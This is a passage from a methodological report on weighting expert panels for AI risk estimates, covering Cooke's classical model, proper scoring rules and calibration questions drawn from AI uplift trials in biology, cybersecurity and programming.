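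Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that using simulated experts is circular, because AI systems would be helping to judge the danger of systems like themselves. More capable systems might slant their answers, and officials may trust AI estimates less than human ones, however accurate they are. Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated experts with human oversight. On the present evidence, simulated experts are most useful for finding faulty questions and giving first estimates of probabilities, and least useful for estimating the counts on which human experts disagree most.

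### The case for equal weights

Dalkey's 1969 report gives the basic argument for treating experts alike. The median of a group's answers is always at least as close to the truth as half of the answers are. Organisers who can't tell good estimators from bad ones are therefore at least as well off using the median as picking one expert at random. Dalkey called this a very weak statement, and organisers could do better if they can tell which experts are good estimators.

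Equal weights also look fair, and earthquake-hazard panels have long used them. No expert has to accept that a colleague counts five times as much, and critics can't accuse the organisers of adjusting the weights to get a convenient answer. But the organisers still choose whom to invite. If six of nine panel members work for AI companies, those companies' employees have two-thirds of the weight. The 34 experts who didn't join SaferAI's panel had a weight of zero, probably more because of their availability than their judgement.

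Recruitment is likely to be easier without a test. Only about one in five of the people SaferAI approached agreed to take part, and a specialist with a reputation to protect may not want a score. However, codenames, which IDEA panels use anyway, would ease that worry, and a dozen test questions would add little work to the 50 estimates experts make each round. Dropping the test may also let in some people who would have refused to take it and would have done badly.

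Equal weighting gives each expert on a panel of nine a ninth of the weight, whereas scoring can concentrate the weight on one or two people. An expert with an extreme estimate can still dominate the average, however. If eight experts expect damage of $1 million and the ninth expects $100 million, the mean is $12 million, and 93 percent of it comes from the ninth expert. The median is only $1 million, but using it would miss the ninth expert's warning if that expert was right.

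Skipping calibration questions saves the most work, but it leaves no way to know who is overconfident. SaferAI's method includes simple calibration exercises as training but doesn't use the results to weight experts. Credentials are no substitute, since Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience and publications are very poor guides to who will estimate well. The best guide is past performance on closely related tasks. Their protocol normally gives experts equal weight, but when nobody can check the real estimates, they regard carefully crafted test questions as the best way to find out whether the experts have useful knowledge.

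## Scoring experts and computing their weights

Organisers who use the classical model turn answers to such test questions into weights by multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score, then scaling the products to add up to one. They can do this in a spreadsheet.

### The calibration score

An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values fall into these ranges, from lowest to highest, with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers count where the true values actually fell and divide by N, the number of questions, to get the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The gap between the observed and expected shares is their relative information:

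I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty range adds nothing to the sum, and the total is zero only if the observed shares equal the expected ones. The test statistic is 2N × I(s, p). If the expert's probabilities are accurate and the questions are unrelated, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a random draw from this distribution is at least as large as the expert's statistic, which Excel computes with CHISQ.DIST.RT(statistic, 3).

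Suppose the head porter puts ten calibration questions to two experts. Expert A's true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the ranges, and Expert B's fall 4, 1, 2 and 3:

A: I = 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044, statistic 0.89, score 0.83

B: I = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.057, statistic 21.1, score 0.0001

A well-calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as A in about 83 percent of tests, but at least as badly as B in only about one in 10,000. Seven of the ten true values fell outside B's 90 percent intervals.

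A's 0.83 is the best possible score with ten questions. A score of 1 would require 5% of the true values to fall below the 5th percentile, which takes at least twenty questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, compare an expert like A with another who gives the same answers except for four medians, which exactly match the true values. A true value equal to the median counts as part of the range below it, so the second expert's pattern is 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score is only 0.39, even though the answers are better. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-square curve fits poorly with only ten questions. They advise against reading much into the difference between two scores above about 0.05, but the weights depend on the exact scores.

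### The information score

The information score compares an expert's distribution with a flat one over a background range. To find this range for a question, the organisers take the lowest and highest values among all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, and usually add 10 percent of the distance between them at each end. The expert's percentiles cut the background range into four pieces, which take up shares r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ of its length. The information on that question is:

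0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The expert's information score is the average over the questions. An expert whose probabilities match the flat distribution scores zero.

Hanea and Nane give examples for percentages, with a background range from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15. The second expert scores higher because almost half of the probability lies between 15 and 17, even though the 90 percent interval is 60 points wide instead of 40.

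Hanea and Nane recommend a background that is flat on a logarithmic scale when the answers to a question span more than four powers of ten, as estimates of attack probabilities easily can. On a linear scale, anyone who gives tiny probabilities looks very informative, even if their interval runs from one in a million to one in a thousand. They say this choice has no theoretical basis, so organisers should try both scales and see whether the weights change.

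### From scores to weights

An expert's unscaled weight is:

calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff α

Now add an Expert C to the panel, and suppose the three information scores are 0.8, 1.6 and 1.4. Without a cutoff, the weights are:

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
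| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 60% |
| B | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 | 1.6 | 0.0002 | 0.01% |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.44 | 40% |

If one true value that lay just inside C's 95th percentile had been slightly higher, C's pattern would be 2, 3, 3, 2, with a calibration score of 0.10 and a weight of 18 percent. If instead one of C's two low misses had landed just above the 5th percentile, C would match A's calibration score and have 64 percent of the weight. Suppose A puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1 percent and C at 10 percent. Their weighted average is 4.6 percent with the weights in the table. It would be 2.6 percent after the first change and 6.7 percent after the second, although each change affects only one borderline answer about something else. A single better answer would change B's pattern to 3, 2, 2, 3 and make B's calibration score eighteen times as high, but B's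 weight would still be only 0.3 percent.

These are global weights, so each expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights instead use the expert's information score on each question rather than the average. If A gave a vague answer to the target question (information score 0.2) and C gave a sharp one (2.0), C's weight on that question would rise from 40 to 79 percent. Experts can therefore lower their own weight on questions they know little about by giving a wide range. But an expert who is overconfident about an unprecedented attack gains weight on that question, and nobody can check the range. In 74 past studies, Hanea and Nane found that item weights gave a more informative combination than global weights 57 percent of the time, but a better calibrated one only 21 percent of the time.

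*Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025) describes three common ways to set the calibration cutoff. Organisers can use a conventional threshold such as 0.05, set the cutoff low enough to include everyone, or optimise it. To optimise it, they try each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, combine the experts who reach it, and score the combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. They keep the cutoff whose combination has the highest product of calibration and information scores.

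An expert with no weight can still affect the result, because every expert's answers help set the background range. If B's answers made that range ten times as wide on every question, A's and C's information scores would both rise by about 2. This would shrink the ratio between their scores and lower C's weight from 40 to about 31 percent. Hanea and Nane report that in a study of melting ice sheets, removing one expert who had zero weight cut the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

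### Why one expert often gets nearly all the weight

Calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Hanea and Nane found information scores between 0.25 and 3.81 among 322 experts in older studies. Expert B would need an information score of about 6,700 to match Expert A's product of calibration and information scores.

Roger Cooke intended the calibration score to dominate the information score. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016), he calls calibration "fast" and information "slow", because large changes in an expert's answers affect the information score only modestly. The information score mainly affects the relative weights of experts with similar calibration, such as A and C.

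Asking more questions widens the gaps between the experts' scores. If the porter asked twenty questions instead of ten and the experts' shares stayed the same, every test statistic would double. A's calibration score would fall from 0.83 to 0.62, but C's would fall from 0.31 to 0.07, and C's weight would drop to 16 percent. This is reasonable up to a point, since twenty answers are better evidence than ten. Because the score depends on the number of questions, N, everyone's score must use the same N. If one expert skips some questions, Cooke's rule uses the smaller number for the whole panel.

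Optimising the cutoff concentrates the weight further. In a study of invasive carp in Lake Erie, eleven experts answered up to fifteen calibration questions about fish stocks and diets. The scores in its supplement, *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, imply that without a cutoff no expert would have had more than 20 percent of the weight. After optimisation, all of it went to the expert with the best calibration score, 0.76. Two others had higher products of calibration and information, but neither could have received all the weight, because the cutoff removes the experts with the lowest calibration scores first.

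The carp study found that leaving out any one of the other ten experts changed nothing. Small panels are often less stable than that. When De Nooy removed one expert at a time from 49 studies, the optimised combinations' calibration scores barely changed in panels of 21 or more but varied more in smaller ones. SaferAI's cyber panel had nine experts, which puts it in the smaller group.

### When nobody passes the cutoff

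If the cutoff is fixed at 0.05 and every expert's calibration score is below it, all the products are zero and the formula gives no weights. An optimised cutoff avoids this by dropping as low as it needs to, but this can hide the fact that the whole panel was poorly calibrated. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the weights for a panel on political violence. All fifteen experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001. The optimised weights still gave one of them 98.2 percent of the total, because that expert's score was about forty times the next best. An official who saw only the combined estimate wouldn't know that it came almost entirely from someone who had failed the calibration test. Hanea and Nane favour equal weights when everyone on a panel is this poorly calibrated.

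Such panels may be common, since 75 percent of the 453 experts in the 45 published studies that Calleo examined scored below 0.05. But low scores can be partly due to the questions. The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, and the political violence panel answered many questions about the same quantities in different regions and periods. A worldwide surge in attacks would push many true values above everyone's ranges at once, and the score would count one surprise as many separate errors. In Calleo's simulations with twenty strongly related questions, about 25 percent of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent or so expected if the questions were independent. Calibration questions about how well several new AI models do on one test could have the same problem.

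Calleo's simplest correction replaces N with the number of independent questions that would carry as much evidence. The political violence panel's 21 questions were worth about 11 independent ones. The best expert's score rose to between 0.01 and 0.10, depending on how Calleo modelled the links between questions, and the rest of the panel still scored badly. In the porter's panel, the correction could change which expert gets the most weight. If the ten questions were worth five, the calibration scores would be 0.93 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.62 for C. C would then have 53 percent of the weight, A 46 percent and B 1 percent.

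### Whether an expert can gain by misreporting

Cooke proved that in the long run, as the number of questions grows, experts get the highest expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. The method has a cutoff because the proof requires one. The proof doesn't guarantee this result for a test of ten questions, and it assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent, with the same probabilities for the four ranges each time.

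An expert who breaks that pattern on purpose can score well while knowing almost nothing. Suppose everyone knows that porters caught between 3 and 999 people on the roofs last year. An expert who gives 0, 1,000 and 1,001 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles can be certain that the true value will fall between the 5th and 50th. Answering 0, 1 and 1,000 puts it between the 50th and 95th. Answering 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 puts it below the 5th, and answering 0, 1 and 2 puts it above the 95th. On ten such questions, an expert who uses each of the first two answers four times and each of the last two once gets the pattern 1, 4, 4, 1 and a calibration score of 0.83. An honest, perfectly calibrated expert averages only about 0.5. The information score would also be high, because each answer has at least two percentiles that are only 1 apart. Organisers would notice answers this absurd, but they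 might not notice an expert who shifts two or three ranges to get the right number of misses.

Competition for weight can also tempt experts to exaggerate. Witkowski (2021) points out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that scoring rules that normally encourage honesty stop doing so if only the top scorer wins a prize, because forecasters can often improve their chance of winning by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold. Optimised weights may create a similar incentive because they often favour a single expert, and an expert who works for an AI company, or campaigns against one, may care a great deal about whose estimate the official sees.

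Experts can most easily misreport their views on the target question. An expert can answer the calibration questions honestly, earn a large weight, and then deliberately bias the one estimate that nobody will ever check. Mixing the target question in with the calibration questions makes this harder, but experts will usually recognise a question about an unprecedented attack.

### Scoring each answer with a proper scoring rule

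The main alternative is to penalize each answer separately and average the penalties. A scoring rule is proper if experts expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a higher expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses S(P, Q) for the expected penalty for reporting the distribution P when one believes Q, so a proper rule satisfies S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P.

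For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who believes the chance is 30 percent and reports 30 percent expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 10 or 50 percent instead raises the expected penalty to 0.25. The Brier score suits yes-or-no questions, which the classical model handles badly. The classical model's version for these questions needs many more calibration questions, and analysts have seldom used it. But the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of one in a thousand from a forecast of one in a million.

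The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the expert gave to what happened. If the event occurs, the penalty is 1.2 for an expert who said 30 percent, 4.6 for one who said 1 percent, and infinite for one who said it was impossible. For a quantity, p is the height of the expert's probability curve at the true value. Three percentiles don't determine that curve, so organisers would have to fill in the rest themselves.

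The quantile score needs only the percentiles. For a stated value q at probability level τ (0.05, 0.5 or 0.95) and a true value y, the penalty is:

τ × (y − q) if the truth is above q, or (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

If 40 groups tried to stop the clock, an expert who gave 10, 30 and 90 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles gets a penalty of 1.5 + 5 + 2.5 = 9. An expert who gave 50, 55 and 60 gets 9.5 + 7.5 + 1 = 18, more than half of it for putting the 5th percentile above the true number. If the true number had been 54, the penalties would have been 16 and 1, because a narrow range gets a lower penalty when it is right. The classical model's calibration score ignores distance, so it treats the second expert's miss by 10 groups the same as a miss by 10,000.

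The quantile score measures distance in the units of the question, so an average over deaths, dollars and percentages would depend mostly on the questions with the largest numbers. According to Hanea and Nane, this is why the classical model instead counts how often the true answers fall in each range. Organisers who prefer the quantile score have to put the questions on a common scale first, for example by taking logarithms or by dividing each expert's penalty by the panel's average.

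Proper scoring rules can also disagree about which forecaster did better. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compares two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. The first was centred on 60 with a wide spread, and the second was centred on 80 with a narrower spread. The first got the better logarithmic score because its wider spread made 190 slightly more probable. The second did better on a score built from quantile penalties because its percentiles were closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues note that a hospital planner would have prepared better with the second forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel add that more data won't resolve such disagreements when both forecasters are imperfect, so organisers have to choose a rule that fits the decision.

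A proper scoring rule can also test the weights that the classical model produces. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, weighted them by their performance on twenty calibration questions, and used the quantile score to judge the combined estimates on forty new questions. Compared with equal weights, the classical weights gave penalties 16 to 19 percent lower without a cutoff, but between 6 percent lower and 1 percent higher with an optimised cutoff. Correcting for related questions generally didn't improve the estimates and sometimes made them slightly worse. The simulated experts were as skilled on the new questions as on the calibration questions, but an uplift panel can't check whether this is true of its own experts.

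## Choosing calibration questions from AI uplift trials

The organisers of an uplift panel can't check whether experts' skill on calibration questions carries over to the target question, so they need calibration questions that resemble it. The closest matches come from uplift trials.

### What makes a question relevant

The head porter wants to know how much an AI system would help students reach the clock. An expert who can say how many people the porters caught on the roofs last year knows the college, but may have no idea what students can do with such a system. Suppose the porter finds a disused tower with similar locks, gives forty students a weekend to reach the top, and lets half of them use the system. To predict how many in each half will succeed, an expert has to judge how able the students are without the system and how much it adds, which are the same two judgements required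 to answer the target question.

The experts also mustn't be able to look up the answers to calibration questions. Under the IDEA protocol they have about two weeks to investigate, so a question about published statistics would mostly test how well they search. Organisers can avoid this by using unpublished results.

Finally, the set needs enough questions to tell experts apart. On five questions, an overconfident expert whose 90 percent intervals contain the truth only 60 percent of the time has a one-in-three chance of missing at most once, which would look respectable. On twenty questions, the chance of doing equally well, with four misses or fewer, is only about 5 percent. These figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about a single trial usually aren't.

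### Ranking the candidates

Uplift trials are the first place to look for calibration questions because they make the same comparison as the target question, but they are scarce and many are small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials and discussed 16 studies with them. The median study had 110 participants, and only six studies were mainly about biology. Three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. If a panel's organisers have access to those results, they could be especially useful because the experts could not look them up.

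Experts can also be scored on questions about benchmarks, the published tests that developers run on their models, for example by predicting when a model will reach a given score. Such questions are plentiful, and most have exact answers within months. But a benchmark measures what a model can do alone, while uplift also depends on what people can do with it. Experts can be wrong about the two in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term, while its own forecasters expected too much from language models in a laboratory. An expert who is generally optimistic about AI's capabilities could therefore earn a high weight on benchmark questions and then overestimate uplift.

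Incident counts, such as next year's number of reported ransomware attacks, come third. They concern real attackers but also depend on how many victims report attacks, and Murray and colleagues point out that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI. Questions about general knowledge of the field come last, because the answers are easy to look up and an expert can know the field well without being able to judge what AI adds.

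This order suits questions about an attacker's chance of success. Incident counts are better for questions about the number of attackers, since people take part in trials because the organisers pay them.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet and the leading language models of the time (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Developers had switched off the models' safety filters for the trial. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

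The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing three core tasks that together model the laboratory side of making a virus. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed all three, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, chance has a large effect on the ratio, which would have been 1.18 if two more people in the AI group had finished.

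Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without, which would have given the trial about a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. The tasks were much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial. Its pooled estimate was that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence). The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5 percent. Other results also suggest a benefit. On one core task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of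 the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the staff tracked. A modest benefit is most likely, but the trial can't exclude a twofold effect or no effect.

### What 77 forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the two success rates. The median forecast was 27 percent for novices with language models and 12 percent for novices without them. Both forecasts were too high, the first by a wide margin.

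The superforecasters were the closest of the three groups, with medians of 16 and 8 percent. The virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 40 and 30 percent, although they knew the most about this kind of work. The biosecurity experts were in between. Experienced virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, or superforecasters may habitually expect ambitious projects to fail.

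The ranking is different for the effect of AI, where the virologists were closest. Their medians imply that language models multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that they double it. The pooled estimate was 1.42.

A simple weighting scheme shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that only these two groups are on the panel and that each gets weight in inverse proportion to its error. For rates and differences, the error is the number of percentage points by which the group was wrong. For ratios, it is the logarithm of the factor by which it was wrong. (The classical model would need each expert's percentiles.)

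| What the organisers score | Trial result | Superforecasters | Virologists | Superforecasters' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates, without and with AI | 6.6%, 5.2% | 8.2%, 16.2% | 30%, 40% | 82% |
| Difference in percentage points | −1.4 | +8 | +10 | 55% |
| Ratio, against the observed one | 0.79 | 1.98 | 1.33 | 36% |
| Ratio, against the pooled estimate | 1.42 | 1.98 | 1.33 | 16% |

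The superforecasters' weight falls from 82 to 16 percent although no forecast changes. An official who heard only that the weights came from "performance on an uplift trial" could not tell which version the organisers had used.

### Why the ratios are weak evidence

The virologists' lead on ratios is fragile because Hong and colleagues produced the pooled estimate after the fact and for a typical task, whereas the forecasters were predicting the share of people who would finish all three core tasks.

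The table's ratios also come from group medians, which can hide what individuals thought. For example, three virologists might forecast success rates of 10, 30 and 35 percent without AI and, in the same order, 40, 35 and 70 percent with it. Their medians are 30 and 40 percent, a ratio of 1.3, but two of the three expected the rate to at least double. To score uplift, organisers need each expert's own ratio.

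The virologists' high baseline estimate also limited the ratio they could predict. Anyone who expects 30 percent of novices to succeed without help can't predict more than a 3.3-fold increase, because at that point every novice succeeds. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, and by that measure the gap between the groups narrows a little, to about 1.6 for the virologists and 2.2 for the superforecasters. Part of the virologists' apparent skill at judging uplift may therefore come from overestimating the baseline, which was their worst mistake.

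The groups may not differ. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with everyone else, none of the four differences in success-rate forecasts was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group, with a p-value of 0.065. The three groups kept the same order in more than 75 percent of the samples the institute redrew from its data. This is fair support for the order, but a weak basis for giving one group several times the weight of another.

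The trial tests forecasts of success rates much better than forecasts of uplift. Even the best group's median forecast, a 16.2 percent success rate with language models, was clearly too high. If that had been the true rate, a trial group of 77 would have produced four or fewer successes only about three times in a thousand. The trial gives weaker evidence against a forecast that AI would double the success rate. If AI had truly doubled it from 5 to 10 percent, four or fewer successes in the AI group would still have occurred about one time in ten.

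For the same reason, organisers should ask experts to predict the observed count rather than the underlying effect. The count has an exact answer, and experts can allow for luck in their ranges. An expert certain that the true rate was 10 percent should still give a 90 percent interval of about 4 to 12 successes out of 77. Outcomes that many participants reach, such as the intermediate steps, would provide more information about uplift than a final outcome that nine people reached.

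The right score depends on what the panel will estimate. SaferAI gave its cyber experts the baselines and asked only for the effect of AI, so skill at estimating success rates without AI would have mattered little. Righetti's model requires both baselines and uplift, because it starts from how many people could succeed without AI and adds an effect. Organisers of a panel for such a model could weight experts separately on each. Based on this one trial, they would have some reason to weight experts unequally on baselines, but hardly any to do so on uplift.

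### Twelve questions from one trial

The Forecasting Research Institute scored its forecasters on 12 questions with known answers, using a scoring rule for percentile forecasts. The top-scoring fifth consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, none of them virologists.

All 77 forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, so their scores can be compared with their answers to a target question. The median probability was 0.3 percent for everyone and 0.18 percent for the top fifteen, so giving those fifteen all the weight would cut the estimate by about 40 percent. That change is small compared with the disagreement on the panel, where a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 percent or less and another quarter said 1 percent or more. Learning the trial's result had a similar effect to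 the weighting. Among the 65 who answered again three months later, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

The twelve questions are related, like those put to the political violence panel, so they provide less evidence than twelve independent questions, which might be nearly enough. Suppose an expert underestimated how hard the work would be for novices, so that three of the twelve true values fall below the 5th percentile, six between the 5th and 50th, three between the 50th and 95th, and none above. If the answers are treated as independent, the expert's calibration score is 0.06. If they carry only as much evidence as four independent answers, the score is 0.48. An organiser who treated the answers as independent might therefore give almost no weight to an expert who had made a single mistake.

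### Forecasts of other trials

A trial in software development shows the gap between judging levels and judging uplift even more clearly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers carry out 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39 percent, machine-learning experts by 38 percent, and the programmers by 24 percent. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the programmers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20 percent.

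Yet the same programmers were good at predicting how long each task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. An organiser who scored them on task times would have given high weights to people who got the direction of AI's effect wrong.

AI has helped novices in biology far more with tasks done entirely at a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, making them roughly the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, where the whole interval for the pooled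 estimate was below 2.63. The two trials measured success differently, but the large gap suggests that predicting uplift on computer tasks and predicting it in the laboratory are different skills. The language models alone often outperformed the novices using them, which is another reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of uplift.

In cybersecurity, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. In the trial, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, and most measured effects weren't statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical training. This result would make a useful calibration question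 for panels that, like Righetti, estimate uplift separately by skill level. The harder attacks would be less useful because almost nobody completed them with or without AI, so an expert could answer correctly by knowing only that the tasks were too hard.

Scoring a panel on too few trials might simply reward experts for their general attitude to AI. An expert who always answers that AI makes no difference would have been 19 percentage points from the truth on the programming trial, while the three groups of forecasters were between 43 and 58 points away. The same answer fits the Active Site data comfortably but is wrong by a factor of four on Zhang and colleagues' problems. Calibration questions should therefore include some trials where AI helped a great deal and some where it didn't. Otherwise, the weights will favor experts whose general view of AI happened to match that year's results.

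### How quickly the questions go stale

All these results concern models that newer ones have long since replaced. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), counted four launches of leading models during the trial. More than a year later, the September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cited the trial on how much language models help novices in a laboratory.

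The answer to a question based on the 2025 trial may already have changed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the language models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. Experts who predicted the 2025 result correctly because they thought beginners would be clumsy may still be right about the next trial, but those who expected the models to give bad advice would need to reconsider. Both groups would get the same score on the 2025 question, so organisers should keep the experts' written reasons along with their numbers.

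The programming result was out of date within a year. On 24 February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first study appeared to finish tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and 47 new recruits 4 percent faster, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. A forecaster who correctly expected a large speed-up might therefore score poorly against this trial.

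As people grow unwilling to work without AI, some trials compare one AI model with another instead of with no AI. In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 on the same eight-hour task. Those with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's final performance in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used Reflection's model Beam with novices who used another company's model, Kimi K3, in a small trial based on written plans, with no laboratory work. The plans written with Beam scored lower.

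Trials that compare a new model with those already available suit a company that wants to know what its release adds. They are a poorer match for a target question whose baseline is a world without AI, or with only the AI of 2023. An expert can accurately judge how much uplift a new model adds over an older one and still have little idea how much the older one already gave.

### Building a stock of predictions

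It is best to collect forecasts before each trial's results are released, so that experts cannot look up the answers. The organisers write down the planned group sizes, the models and the exact outcomes. Each expert then gives percentiles for each group and for the ratio between them. A third party stores the dated answers, so nobody can falsely claim afterwards to have expected the result. The co-author writing for METR found the registered predictions a very useful reference point for interpreting the Active Site result.

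A panel that can't wait for a new trial can draw questions from one that has ended but hasn't been published. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and its results came out in late May. During those gaps of four to six months, the people running a trial may know an answer that the experts don't, which is what a calibration question requires.

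The supply of calibration questions will grow slowly. The same METR post proposes laboratory trials about every six months. If each trial yields four independent questions, collecting twenty would take two and a half years, and by then the first four would concern outdated models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, although adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also calls for regular repeats, because users' skills change along with the models. Until regular trials exist, organisers will have to draw on smaller trials in several fields and accept that some are less relevant.

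Repeating the 2025 trial with newer models would make it possible to score some existing forecasts. After learning the 2025 result, the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents predicted that such a repeat would find a median success rate with AI of 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged from 6 to 7.5 percent, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The forecasters had just seen the 2025 result and one another's answers, so their agreement may reflect a shared starting point more than knowledge of the new models. A repeat would also show whether the experts who did best on the first trial do best again.

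## Checking whether scores say anything about rare attacks

An expert could predict the results of every uplift trial better than anyone else and still be a poor judge of rare attacks. The trials measure results that perhaps 5 to 70 percent of participants achieve. The target question often concerns an event with a yearly chance of one in a thousand or less, and hardly anyone has a track record of predicting such events.

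### What ordinary scores miss

Suppose two experts both give 10, 30 and 90 as their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of groups that will try to stop the clock next year. One thinks the chance of more than 500 groups is 4 percent, and the other thinks it is 0.1 percent. Both beliefs fit the same percentiles, so the classical model gives them the same calibration score, however many questions they answer this way.

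Asking for a 99.9th percentile as well would hardly help. If the true answer exceeds an expert's 99.9th percentile one time in a hundred, instead of one in a thousand, there is still an 82 percent chance that this won't happen on any of twenty questions. Good calibration at one level also doesn't guarantee good calibration at another. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* cites a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which people's 90 percent intervals were too narrow, their 70 percent intervals about right and their 50 percent intervals too wide.

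Proper scoring rules can use a stated tail probability directly, but they barely react to it in a year without an attack:

| Stated yearly chance | Brier, no attack | Brier, attack | Logarithmic, no attack | Logarithmic, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |

In a year without an attack, the expert who said 0.1 percent beats the one who said 1 percent by about 0.0001 on the Brier score. Someone who says 51 percent instead of 50 for an event that happens gains about a hundred times as much. If organisers average ordinary and rare questions together, the ordinary ones will therefore determine the ranking. The logarithmic score separates the first two experts more clearly, but mostly in a year when an attack happens.

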